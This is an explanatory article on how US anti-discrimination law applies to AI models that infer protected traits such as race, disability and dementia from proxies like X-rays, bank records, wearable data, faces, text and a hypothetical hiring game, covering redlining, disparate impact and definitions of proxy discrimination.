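# Anti-discrimination law and AI that infers protected traits from behavior and body signals

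## Protected traits, two kinds of discrimination, and proxies

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and insurers from basing certain decisions on characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, which are known as protected traits. The law developed around human decision-makers, who usually know an applicant's sex and approximate age and can choose whether to act on them. Many of these decisions now rely partly on AI models that predict how well an applicant will work or whether a borrower will repay. Such a model can infer a protected trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as typing rhythm, a voice recording or gaps in a work history. This can happen even if nobody gives the model information about the trait, and the firm using the model may not know that the trait affects its predictions. Whether this counts as discrimination depends on legal concepts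 that are decades older than the models.

### Separate lists for separate sectors

Congress has passed a series of statutes against discrimination by private firms, each with its own sector and its own list of traits. The best known is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers with fifteen or more employees. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment statutes, provides the text in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. It lists five traits, which do not include age or disability. Other acts protect workers from age and disability discrimination, and the North Carolina Office of State Human Resources' *Types of Discrimination* covers them together. EEOC's *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* also lists genetic information as a protected trait.

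Housing and credit have their own statutes. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, under the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*. It applies to cities and homeowners' insurers as well as landlords, according to the Department of Justice's *The Fair Housing Act*. The Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives a different list of protected traits for lending in general.

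| Sector | Federal statute | Traits it lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | Title VII | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin |
| Employment | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Age, from 40 up |
| Employment | Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability |
| Employment and health insurance | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Genetic information |
| Housing and home loans | Fair Housing Act | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, familial status, handicap |
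| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance |
| Health insurance | Affordable Care Act | Health status |

The Fair Housing Act does not list age, so a landlord who turns away a 62-year-old for being 62 does not breach it, but a lender who refuses the same person a loan for that reason does breach the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Someone denied a mortgage because of a disability can bring a claim under the Fair Housing Act. If the same person is denied a car loan because of the disability, they have no claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which does not list disability.

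The rules vary most in insurance. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, note that federal law bars health insurers from using genetic information, while the rules for life insurers differ by state. Some insurers may therefore be allowed to use a genetic test result that others cannot.

### Treatment and impact

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. In an example from an EEOC fact sheet, an employer requires applicants over 50 to take a physical agility test because it believes they are less fit for the job, but lets younger applicants skip it.

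Disparate impact can occur without any such act, when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reported on an EEOC complaint against a company that gave every candidate the same strength tests, with the same machine and pass mark for men and women. The complaint concerned the difference in results. About 87 percent of men and 30 percent of women passed the test for "heavy" jobs, and about 94 percent of men and 47 percent of women passed the test for "medium-heavy" jobs.

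A gap like that does not decide the case, because the employer may argue business necessity, the defense that the needs of the job or business justify the practice. The challenger may then point to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Under Title VII, business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination, so whether a firm can use it to defend a test or a model depends on the kind of claim it faces.

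European and British law make a similar distinction. Direct discrimination corresponds closely, though not exactly, to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination to disparate impact.

### Redlining

A decision-maker barred from using a protected trait can use a proxy, something correlated with the trait. The standard example is redlining, which Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for the loan. In the United States, redlined neighborhoods were mostly urban and often Black. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, redlined from its founding in 1934 until the 1960s. Its staff held that no loan could be economically sound in a neighborhood where Black people lived or might come to live, and its 1938 manual warned of the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". The Fair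 Housing Act outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968.

The district in this story is a proxy, meaning a variable or a pattern a model has learned that stands in for a trait without explicitly identifying it. A lender that collects applicants' addresses but not their race can still end up sorting them by race if the city is segregated.

*New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose, Snowden and colleagues, 2022) found that the Federal Housing Administration was already excluding Black neighborhoods before another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew its maps in the 1930s, and that it changed little afterwards. Many people trace the word "redlining" to those maps, which showed the riskiest districts in red. The corporation never released them to private lenders, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods*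 (2021).

The maps do show that a proxy can cover most of a group even when most of the people it covers are outside that group. In nine of the ten largest US cities of the time, according to research summarized by NBER, more than 80 percent of Black households lived in red districts, yet about 85 percent of the households in those districts were white. A lender who refused every red district would have shut out most Black households in these cities, along with a larger number of white households.

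Institutions that practiced redlining knowingly used geography as a proxy for race. Prince and Schwarcz describe banks and insurers that turned to geography once the law stopped them from considering race openly. That account fits private firms better than the Federal Housing Administration, whose manual was open about race, but both knew what the proxy stood for. The Federal Reserve classes redlining as a form of disparate treatment. The proxy did not have to predict well, and Prince and Schwarcz cite research that found little statistical support for insurers' redlining as a measure of risk.

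Predictive models change both of these things. A proxy can enter a model without anyone choosing it, and it stays because it predicts something the firm legitimately wants to know. This is a learned proxy. Defining when its use amounts to proxy discrimination takes more care than redlining requires.

### Why deleting the trait does not delete the information

A developer builds a predictive model out of past cases. Each case pairs a set of inputs, meaning whatever the firm has recorded about a person, with an outcome that is already known. The outcome the model is trained to predict is the target variable. A car insurer might take its policyholders' records as the inputs and the claims it later paid as the target variable. The training procedure then adjusts a formula until its scores come as close as possible to the known outcomes. In the familiar least-squares version, it makes this sum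 as small as it can:

Σ (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ stands for the inputs of person i, yᵢ for that person's actual outcome, and r(xᵢ) for the score the formula gives. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that the ideal score for a new applicant is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. The firm picks a cut-off and accepts applicants who score above it. This procedure does not distinguish inputs that cause the outcome from inputs that are only correlated with it, and the developer does not need a theory of which inputs should matter.

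Researchers have long known that leaving the protected trait out of the inputs is generally not enough to prevent discrimination, as *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) notes, because other variables can encode the same group membership. Computer scientists call this safeguard fairness through unawareness. It is easy to check, since an inspector only has to read the list of inputs, and it is compulsory for credit scoring in the United States.

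Many features together can predict a protected trait even when each one is nearly uninformative. *Classification* gives the example of a visit to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. You can learn almost nothing about a person's sex from one visit, but a lot from a whole browsing history.

Many features that each barely predict a trait can together predict it accurately. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent features. Guessing a person's group from one feature would be right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With 100 features, accuracy rises to 84 percent, and with 400 to about 98 percent. This happens because, when the features are added together, the difference between the group averages grows in proportion to the number of features, while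 the noise grows only with its square root. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a browsing history or a log of mouse positions can contain thousands of them.

The trait is redundant in a large enough set of inputs. If the developer deletes it and retrains the model, the model can reconstruct it from the remaining inputs and end up with much the same formula. *Classification* gives the hypothetical example of a start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA carries information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so the model ends up using ancestry although nobody supplied it, and removing a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

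The effect of deleting a protected trait in a given case is less clear than the general warning suggests. The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* test it on 5,000 simulated people, half of them in a protected group. The outcome depends mainly on a hidden quality, roughly "ability to repay", and slightly on group membership. A proxy, something like a ZIP code in a segregated city, reflects both ability and group. A model that uses all three variables gives the two groups average scores that differ by 0.105, which is the true difference in outcomes. A model that uses only the proxy gives a difference of 0.147. The notes conclude that dropping the trait widened the gap because the model relied more on the proxy.

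That is only partly right, because the second model lost the ability variable as well as the trait. If only the trait is removed, the same equations give a gap of roughly 0.04, so deleting the trait alone shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. The gap is wider when the firm also lacks a good measure of what it cares about. This second situation is probably more common, since lenders don't observe ability to repay directly and have to rely on variables that resemble the ZIP code.

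Prince and Schwarcz make the general point more strongly, calling proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the forbidden trait helps predict the target variable in a way that no other available data capture more directly. Better data on what drives the outcome make a proxy less useful, as the simulation also suggests.

### A hiring game

According to Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, hiring tools already score applicants on factors such as commute distance, employment gaps and behavioral assessment results. A hypothetical behavioral assessment can show how these ideas work together while keeping the facts simple.

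An employer asks everyone who applies for a customer-support job to play a ten-minute browser game. The player has to click some of the shapes that appear on the screen and ignore others, against the clock. The software records the reaction time for every click and the mouse position many times a second. To build the scoring model, the employer had its current staff play the same game and used their latest performance ratings as the target variable. The model learned which patterns of play go with high ratings, and now scores applicants on that basis. People with a certain cognitive condition tend to get lower scores. The game has no questions about health, none of the inputs has a medical name, and the employer only wanted to find good workers.

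The model's target variable, the performance rating, is a manager's opinion of someone's work. If managers favor people who answer quickly, or have judged colleagues with the condition harshly, the model will reproduce that bias in its scores. Quick reactions may also really make someone better at this job. An applicant with a low score cannot tell which explanation is true, and very likely the employer cannot either.

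The game raises three questions:

- Does the model detect the condition? Perhaps only two or three of the current staff have it, so the model can hardly have learned to recognize it as such. It may still have learned a pattern of slow, uneven responses that picks out people with the condition quite well.
- Does the model rely on it? The recordings may reveal who has the condition while the score depends on something else in them, such as how many wrong shapes a player clicks. In that case information about the condition is present and does no work.
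- Does any law forbid that? Every applicant played the same game under the same rules, which makes it look like a matter of disparate impact, as with the strength test. But the condition first has to be one that a statute on employment protects, and the employer may never have known that any applicant had it.

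## How models infer health, cognition and other traits from unexpected data

Whether the hiring game's model detects the cognitive condition depends on what traces the condition leaves in clicks and mouse movements, and on what the model learns from them in training. Researchers have studied the same problem in X-rays, tissue slides, bank records, fitness trackers, faces and text. In some of these studies, a model detects a trait that human experts cannot see in the same data. But accuracy varies widely, and a model sometimes scores well by picking up something other than the trait, such as which machine took the picture.

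### From weak traces to an inference

Health conditions often show up as small changes in many kinds of ordinary data, and early dementia is a well-measured example. Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, matched US credit records to Medicare data for about 2.4 million older people. One year before a dementia diagnosis, the chance of being behind on a payment was 1.5 percentage points above its baseline, a relative rise of 19.5 percent. That implies a rate of about 9.2 percent instead of 7.7, so a lender can infer almost nothing about a customer's memory from one late payment.

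Several traces together tell more, as with the browsing history. If they are independent of one another, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

Each k is how many times more common a trace is among people with the condition than among people without it. If 2 percent of a group has the condition (odds of 1 to 49), one trace with a k of 1.2 raises a person's probability of having it to 2.4 percent. Ten such traces raise it to 11 percent, and twenty raise it to 44 percent. Overlap between the traces makes the true rise smaller.

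Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the simplest scoring models already compute a weighted sum of their inputs. The model therefore needs no separate step to diagnose anyone. A neural network can also construct the traces themselves. It passes the raw data through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate lists form its representation of the case. The layers can compute a faint texture across thousands of pixels in an X-ray, which might reveal something about the patient even though no single pixel does.

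Training determines how much weight each trace gets. In the least-squares version, the procedure repeatedly adjusts the weight on a trace z, measured from its average, by an amount proportional to this sum:

Σ zᵢ (yᵢ − r(xᵢ))

The part in brackets is the error the model still makes on person i. The weight keeps changing until the trace is no longer correlated with those errors. If the employer's current staff who click slowly tend to have low ratings, the model will count slow clicking against applicants, whether the cause is a cognitive condition, a sore wrist or an old laptop.

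### Intended, incidental and unused inference

Some developers set out to infer a protected trait. According to Georgetown University, a team that includes Gresenz is developing algorithms to identify people with early dementia from their financial behavior, with the aim of helping them get diagnosed sooner. Because dementia is the target variable, the people involved know that the model infers it.

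In other cases, a model learns to infer a trait while being trained for a different task. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, examined classifiers that detect disease from eye photographs and chest X-rays. In one of the data sets, PAPILA, which covers 420 eyes, the healthy people are younger than the glaucoma patients. A classifier trained on PAPILA only to detect glaucoma can therefore gain accuracy by estimating age.

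Sharma measured the effect using AUC, the standard metric in this research. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing age and sex information from the PAPILA classifiers' inputs lowered their AUC by up to 0.09. Sharma then retrained them on pairs of diseased and healthy eyes from people of similar age. Removing the same information no longer measurably lowered the AUC, so age had helped only because it predicted the diagnosis in that data set. The classifiers still detected glaucoma in the matched pairs, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.80.

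A by-product like this can grow without changing the model's overall accuracy. When Sharma trained one of the underlying image models further on the PAPILA photographs, its AUC for glaucoma stayed the same, but in healthy eyes its glaucoma score followed age almost twice as closely as before. Healthy older patients would be more likely to get a false alarm.

A representation can also contain information about a trait that the decision does not depend on. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested three general-purpose image models on chest X-rays. From their representations, a simple classifier could predict sex with an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00, age between 0.78 and 0.90, and race between 0.68 and 0.78. RAD-DINO, which according to Sharma learned from images alone, had the highest figures. A hospital could build a pneumonia detector on RAD-DINO that does not use age, sex or race,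 but it would need separate tests of the model's internals to find out whether the detector uses them.

Most published studies deliberately train a model to detect a given trait. They show that the data contain information about the trait, but a model trained to predict something else may or may not pick it up.

### Medical images

In the best-known result on race, a team of radiologists and computer scientists trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, using three collections of more than 220,000 images each. They circulated the study as *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) and published it a year later as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). Their main network reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Black patients, although radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from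 these images. A model trained on one collection kept an AUC of at least 0.96 for Black patients on the other two.

Banerjee and colleagues could not isolate what the networks used to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses with 0.61 at most. After the team dimmed the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one collection and 0.94 in another. When they divided the images into nine squares and trained on one square at a time, the AUC for telling white patients from others ranged from 0.60 to 0.88. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the researchers could not tell they were X-rays.

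The main objection to results like these is that a model may have learned something about the hospital instead of the patient. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for detecting COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned which institution an image came from.

Testing at other hospitals makes this explanation less likely for race, but doesn't rule it out. A local quirk, such as a label in the corner of the image, would not carry over from one hospital to the next, but a practice common to American hospitals would. For example, if Black patients were more often X-rayed lying in bed, the angle of view would help reveal their race in all three collections. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research that found this angle to be a major contributor to race detection.

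*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that a network could predict race from a single magnetic-resonance image of the heart with very high accuracy, but was noticeably less accurate when given only the heart's outline. Most of the difference between images of Black and white patients was outside the heart. The groups also differed in the year of their scans, and the network focused on areas with image artifacts half of the time.

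Whether the signal comes from the body or the camera may make little difference to a patient who gets a worse decision, since a score that tracks race through the camera angle still tracks race. But the source affects how long the inference lasts, because new equipment or a new hospital can break a pattern that depends on the camera, and the developer may not notice.

The race study also showed that a network can learn information about a trait it was not trained to predict. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network they had trained to find disease, then trained only a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that such networks are likely to use cues about race in their decisions, but the experiment does not establish that. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* later found about as much information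 about race in diagnostic models as in a baseline network trained on ImageNet, which consists of everyday photographs rather than X-rays. Much of the information is probably present in the X-ray images themselves, and almost any capable network will preserve it.

Insurance status is harder to infer from a medical image because it is a fact about a patient's finances. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) predicted insurance type from X-rays with an AUC of 0.70, but the network relied mainly on bone edges and joints, which suggested that it was estimating age. Americans become eligible for public insurance at 65, so age alone would be a strong predictor of insurance type.

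Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, removed that explanation by leaving out everyone aged 65 or over. They also left out all images that showed disease or medical devices. Their best network distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of 0.70 on the remaining 36,255 images from one collection and 0.68 on 6,261 images from another. Age, race and sex together predicted insurance with an AUC of only 0.59. Training on white patients alone barely changed the result in the larger collection but lowered it in the smaller one.

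Chen and colleagues think part of the signal lies in the body, shaped by nutrition, stress and access to care, because the result was strongest in a dataset from a single site. This is weak support, because patients at one hospital still arrive through different departments, which may use different machines, and the study mixed X-rays taken from the front with X-rays taken from the back. The networks could partly be detecting how a patient came to be X-rayed, which plausibly differs between people with public and private insurance.

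An AUC of 0.70 is far too low to tell what insurance a particular patient has, but it is enough to separate groups. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.70 means the averages are about three quarters of a standard deviation apart. A firm that selected everyone above the midpoint between the averages would accept about 64 percent of one group and 36 percent of the other.

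In the largest study so far, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.3 million microscope slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients of one New York health system. They trained models for 25 organs, leaving out organs such as the prostate and uterus when predicting sex.

| Trait | Average AUC across organs | Highest | Lowest |
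| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.83 | 0.97 (stomach) | 0.59 (pancreas) |
| Age group | 0.73 | 0.88 (breast) | 0.55 (pancreas) |
| Self-reported race | 0.66 | 0.79 (skin) | 0.53 (pancreas) |

Because the groups might have different diseases, the team also trained models on sets of cases with similar diagnoses. Performance fell, but the models could still predict sex from stomach tissue with an AUC of 0.87 and race from skin with an AUC of 0.73. The health system stains and scans its slides centrally, which reduces differences in equipment but means that the figures describe one laboratory's slides. The results for race are far below those for chest X-rays and close to chance in the pancreas, so how much a model can infer depends heavily on the part of the body shown.

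### Wearables

Fitness trackers and smartwatches continuously record how people move and sleep. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that Apple trained on more than 2.5 billion hours of wearable data from 162,000 people. The model learned from measures of behavior, whereas earlier models of this type mostly learned from raw sensor readings. The team tested it on 57 health-related tasks, which included classifying individuals and tracking changes in their health. It did particularly well at predicting sleep, and adding the raw sensor data improved its performance further.

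*Beyond the Clinic* (2025) found that adding wearable data to medical records improved predictions for a range of conditions, including diabetes, obesity, depression and anxiety. For heart failure, the gain in AUC was a modest 2 percent. Simple summaries of the wearable data outperformed a general-purpose time-series model by about 4 percent on average, so a firm could attempt similar predictions without Apple's resources.

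These health-prediction studies cover people who wear a device. The accuracy they report may not hold for, say, employees whose company hands out trackers, since people who choose to buy a tracker probably differ in health and habits from those who don't.

### Spending and credit records

Gresenz and colleagues found that people with dementia had a higher risk of late payment in every quarter of the seven years before diagnosis, and lower credit scores in every quarter of the last six and a half. In the final year before diagnosis, the average drop in score was between 5.3 and 7.3 points. The team repeated the analysis with the dates of other diagnoses to check whether illness in general was the cause, and the results supported dementia as the explanation. An earlier study of 81,364 people had found the same kind of effect among older people living alone. Gresenz and colleagues used better-matched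 data and found effects two to three times as large in that group.

Bank records are more detailed than credit files. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used records from a large British bank to compare 16,742 customers who had lost the capacity to manage their money with 50,226 customers of similar age, sex, income and neighborhood. The comparison covered 344 measures over ten years. Most differences were small. In the last five of those years, the share of people who paid for a hotel was 9.6 percentage points lower in the group that lost capacity, and the share who spent money on gardening was 7.9 points lower. That group also logged in to online banking about one time fewer per month and asked for more PIN resets.

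The largest difference by far was in attendance allowance, a British benefit for people who need help with personal care. The share who received it was 29.8 percentage points higher. This payment is close to direct information about a customer's health, and a bank that wanted to avoid using health information could remove it from the data. Removing every trace of health from hotel and gardening expenses would be much harder.

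The differences appeared in a rough order. Spending on charity, insurance and household bills was higher ten years ahead. Travel declined about eight years ahead, and spending on self-care declined about six years ahead. Financial errors such as lost cards increased only in the last two years. A model given an account's history therefore has more evidence to use than one given a single month.

Trendl and colleagues had no medical diagnoses and relied on what the person with power of attorney told the bank. Some of the customers may therefore have lost capacity for reasons other than dementia, and some of the comparison group may have had undetected dementia. Neither study built a detector, and a difference between group averages doesn't establish that a model could identify individuals with useful accuracy. The Georgetown project is trying to find out whether a model can.

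A lender's model could still act on the disease without identifying anyone who has it. The lower credit scores in the study by Gresenz and colleagues are a mild example. Missed payments lower anyone's score, whatever the reason, and they are what the lender wants to predict. A model that marked customers down for no longer booking hotels would be harder to defend on that basis, because giving up travel does not itself cost the lender money.

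### Faces

The evidence from faces is more disputed. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues used AI to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. The estimates predicted the graduates' school rank, pay and seniority. In the 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues report that the estimates predict about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background, and are only weakly related to test scores.

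The economists think a face could reveal personality because genes and hormones influence both, and because the way others perceive a person may shape that person's character, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of them work. It also mentions how people present themselves in photographs, and critics could easily argue that this explains the results instead. A graduate who pays for a professional portrait may well be more conscientious, but the model would then be picking up the style of the portrait rather than the face. Gizmodo calls the work "AI phrenology" and notes that investigations have found commercial personality tests to be extremely unreliable.

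Using pay as the test has a further problem, because employers also see faces. If they prefer to hire and promote people with a certain look, a model that measured only that look would predict careers well, even if it were wrong about everyone's personality. The study is better evidence that photographs predict how the labor market treats people than that they show what people are like. For discrimination law, predicting that treatment may be more troubling, since a model trained on past careers would learn past employers' preferences, and a photograph also shows race, sex and approximate age.

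### Text

The detectors for images needed thousands of labeled examples, but anyone can prompt a general-purpose language model to infer a writer's traits from text. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, cites work in which such models inferred people's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation without direct identifiers. Only 5.8 percent of the published research it reviewed dealt with this kind of indirect inference.

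Inference from text works the same way as inference from bank records. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) notes that language models can combine weak signals from across a text, and its test has the model use meaning, context and style as clues. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) adds that a model's inferences may accumulate over repeated conversations.

A more recent test, *InferPriv* (2026), gives the model a single outgoing message and allows up to three guesses at a private attribute of the person who wrote it. If the message asks for transport or a particular meal, the model has to name the underlying attribute, such as a disability or a religion, and not just the practical request. Employers and landlords receive many messages like this. When someone asks to move an interview to another day, the request, wording and timing may together suggest a medical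 condition that the person has not disclosed.

### When most of the people flagged do not have the condition

A detector can be accurate by the usual measures and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 10,000 people play the hiring game and 2 percent of them, or 200, have the cognitive condition. Suppose also that a detector using the game's recordings has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning it flags 80 percent of people with the condition, and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning it clears 90 percent of people without it.

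| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have the condition | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Do not have it | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 1,140 people, of whom 160 (14 percent) have the condition and 980 do not. Most of the flags are wrong because people without the condition outnumber those with it 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. For half of the flags to be right, the specificity would have to rise to about 98.4 percent.

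The same arithmetic applies to actual health models. *Development and validation of a Cog‐Free risk predicting tool for dementia* compared eight models that predict who will develop dementia. The best had an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 78 percent and a specificity of 81 percent, yet only 32 percent of the people it flagged went on to develop the disease. These figures imply that about one in ten people in the test group developed dementia. If only 2 percent of a group developed it, the same model would be right for about 8 percent of the people it flagged.

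One of the eight models had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on its training data but 0.59 on people outside that data. An employer who tests a game only on the staff used to build its model could similarly overestimate its accuracy on new people.

Wrong inferences also cause harm. If the employer in the example rejects everyone the detector flags, 980 people lose the chance of a job because they played like someone with a condition they don't have. They may have just used an old laptop or slept badly. They have no diagnosis to cite, so whether disability law protects them depends on how it treats mistaken inferences about health. The employer also rejects the 160 flagged applicants who do have the condition, including any who would have been good at the job.

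The game's actual model produces a score and never flags anyone, which makes the errors harder to see. A pattern that resembles the condition lowers an applicant's score, but whether the applicant falls below the cut-off also depends on the rest of the score. No list of the 1,140 exists, so neither the employer nor the applicants can check who they are.

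## What makes a variable a proxy

If people with the cognitive condition tend to play the hiring game slowly and unevenly, playing that way is some evidence of the condition. This correlation alone is a weak reason to call the pattern of play a proxy, because almost every variable correlates at least slightly with some protected trait. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The result correlates with race, but if a clinic uses it to predict who will get sickle-cell anemia, calling it a proxy for race would be odd, because race has much less to do with the disease than the variant does.

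Scholars have therefore looked for something more than correlation, and they disagree about what it is.

### Why the variable is useful

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms members of a protected group and whose usefulness to the firm derives "at least in part" from that fact. A firm that wants to exclude the group meets the second condition on purpose, as many redlining lenders did. A firm can also meet it unknowingly if the protected trait predicts something the firm has a legitimate interest in, such as future insurance claims. They class the deliberate version as disparate treatment and the unknowing version as a special case of disparate impact.

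Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns to give African Americans better access to testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. It also means that the higher price disproportionately affects people with the genetic risk. If the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is a proxy for genetic information.

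They reach the opposite conclusion about race, even though the higher price probably falls disproportionately on Black applicants. Membership predicts claims because of genes, so adding race to the model would not change how predictive membership is. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that variables such as income and access to healthcare explain any difference in life expectancy between Black and other applicants. If the insurer has no data on those variables, race itself would help predict claims, and membership of a largely Black group would be predictive partly for that reason. The same variable could therefore be a proxy for race at one insurer but not at another.

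The Federal Reserve uses a stricter version of this definition, in which a variable is a proxy only if its predictive power comes entirely from its association with the group. Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that whether a variable is a proxy then depends on the target variable. This is inconvenient for a lender that wants to vet a variable once and use it in several models. But the sickle-cell test suggests that the dependence is right, because a result that is harmless in a diagnosis could well be a proxy for race in a lending model.

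### A worked example

Small numbers show what it means for a variable to borrow its predictive power from a trait. Suppose 20 percent of people with trait D make an insurance claim, and 10 percent of people without it. A second feature, X, makes no difference to either rate. But 60 percent of people with X have D, compared with 20 percent of people without X. The claim rates are then:

With X: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%

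Without X: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

An insurer that knows X but not D will find that X predicts claims, and will charge people with X a third more. If it learns who has D, it no longer has a reason to charge more for X, because people with D claim at a rate of 20 percent and people without it at 10 percent, whether or not they have X.

The gap between 16 and 12 is the product of two differences:

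gap = (20% − 10%) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4 percentage points

It would be zero if D did not predict claims, or if X revealed nothing about D.

Using X also harms people with D, as the first condition requires. Suppose half of all customers have X, and the insurer sets each price to match expected claims. If it ignores X, everyone pays for a 14 percent risk. If it uses X, on average people with D pay for a 15 percent risk and people without D pay for a risk of about 13.3 percent. A third of the people without D have X, and they pay for a 16 percent risk although their real risk is 10 percent.

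In the Facebook example, adding the trait to the model removes either all of a variable's predictive power or none of it. Real variables usually fall somewhere in between. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, describes a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but uses ZIP codes to predict repayment, and so disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. ZIP codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment if the bank added race to the model. Hellman concludes that Prince and Schwarcz's definition misses this case.

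That reading requires the predictive power to come only from the trait. The definition requires this only "at least in part," so it covers the bank if even some of the ZIP code's predictive power comes from its link with race. The drawback of this looser wording is that it sets no minimum share. If a trait predicts the target variable at all, a great many variables will get a small part of their predictive power from their link with that trait.

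### Causal, opaque and indirect proxies

Prince and Schwarcz divide proxy discrimination into three types according to why the trait predicts the outcome.

- **Causal:** The trait itself produces the outcome. Almost everyone with the gene variant for Huntington's disease develops the disease, and no other variable helps predict who will. A model without access to the genetic test could use family medical history or visits to a support group's website.
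- **Opaque:** The trait predicts the outcome through something that nobody can yet measure well, or that nobody understands. Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, but insurers have had little direct data on how carefully anyone drives. Prince, in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for insurance legislators, gives shopping at a men's clothing store as a possible stand-in for gender in car insurance.
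- **Indirect:** The trait predicts the outcome only because it stands in for something the firm could measure but has not. If a job suits tall people and the application data omit height, a model might use applicants' Netflix viewing to estimate their sex, because sex predicts height.

One trait can predict an outcome in all three ways. Sex predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through habits an insurer could record, such as smoking, and partly through social roles that are hard to measure. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that separating the three is immensely difficult in practice.

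### Is proxy discrimination inevitable?

Prince and Schwarcz claim that proxy discrimination by AI is close to inevitable, but only for traits they call "directly predictive", meaning that no neutral data available to the model capture the trait's predictive power more directly. Causal and opaque proxies involve such traits. If the law bars the model from using one, training shifts weight to inputs that correlate with it. Removing obvious substitutes, such as family history, shifts the weight to less obvious ones, and more data give the model more substitutes.

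Part of this claim is true by definition. If no neutral data capture the trait's predictive power more directly, a model can recover that power only through stand-ins for the trait. The open questions are how much the model recovers and how often the condition holds.

A proxy may recover only a small part of the difference in risk between groups. In the worked example, people with and without D differ in risk by 10 percentage points, but pricing by X produces an average difference of only 1.7. A firm with few past cases may recover almost nothing, and Tschantz points out that a model limited to simple formulas may be unable to combine inputs that together reveal the trait. The firm also has to obtain the data. *Private Again* (2026) argues that proxy discrimination collapses once AI agents let people deal with businesses anonymously, because a lender cannot price a loan by ZIP code without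 knowing where the applicant lives. Anonymity would not help someone playing the hiring game, because the employer needs the recording of their play to score them.

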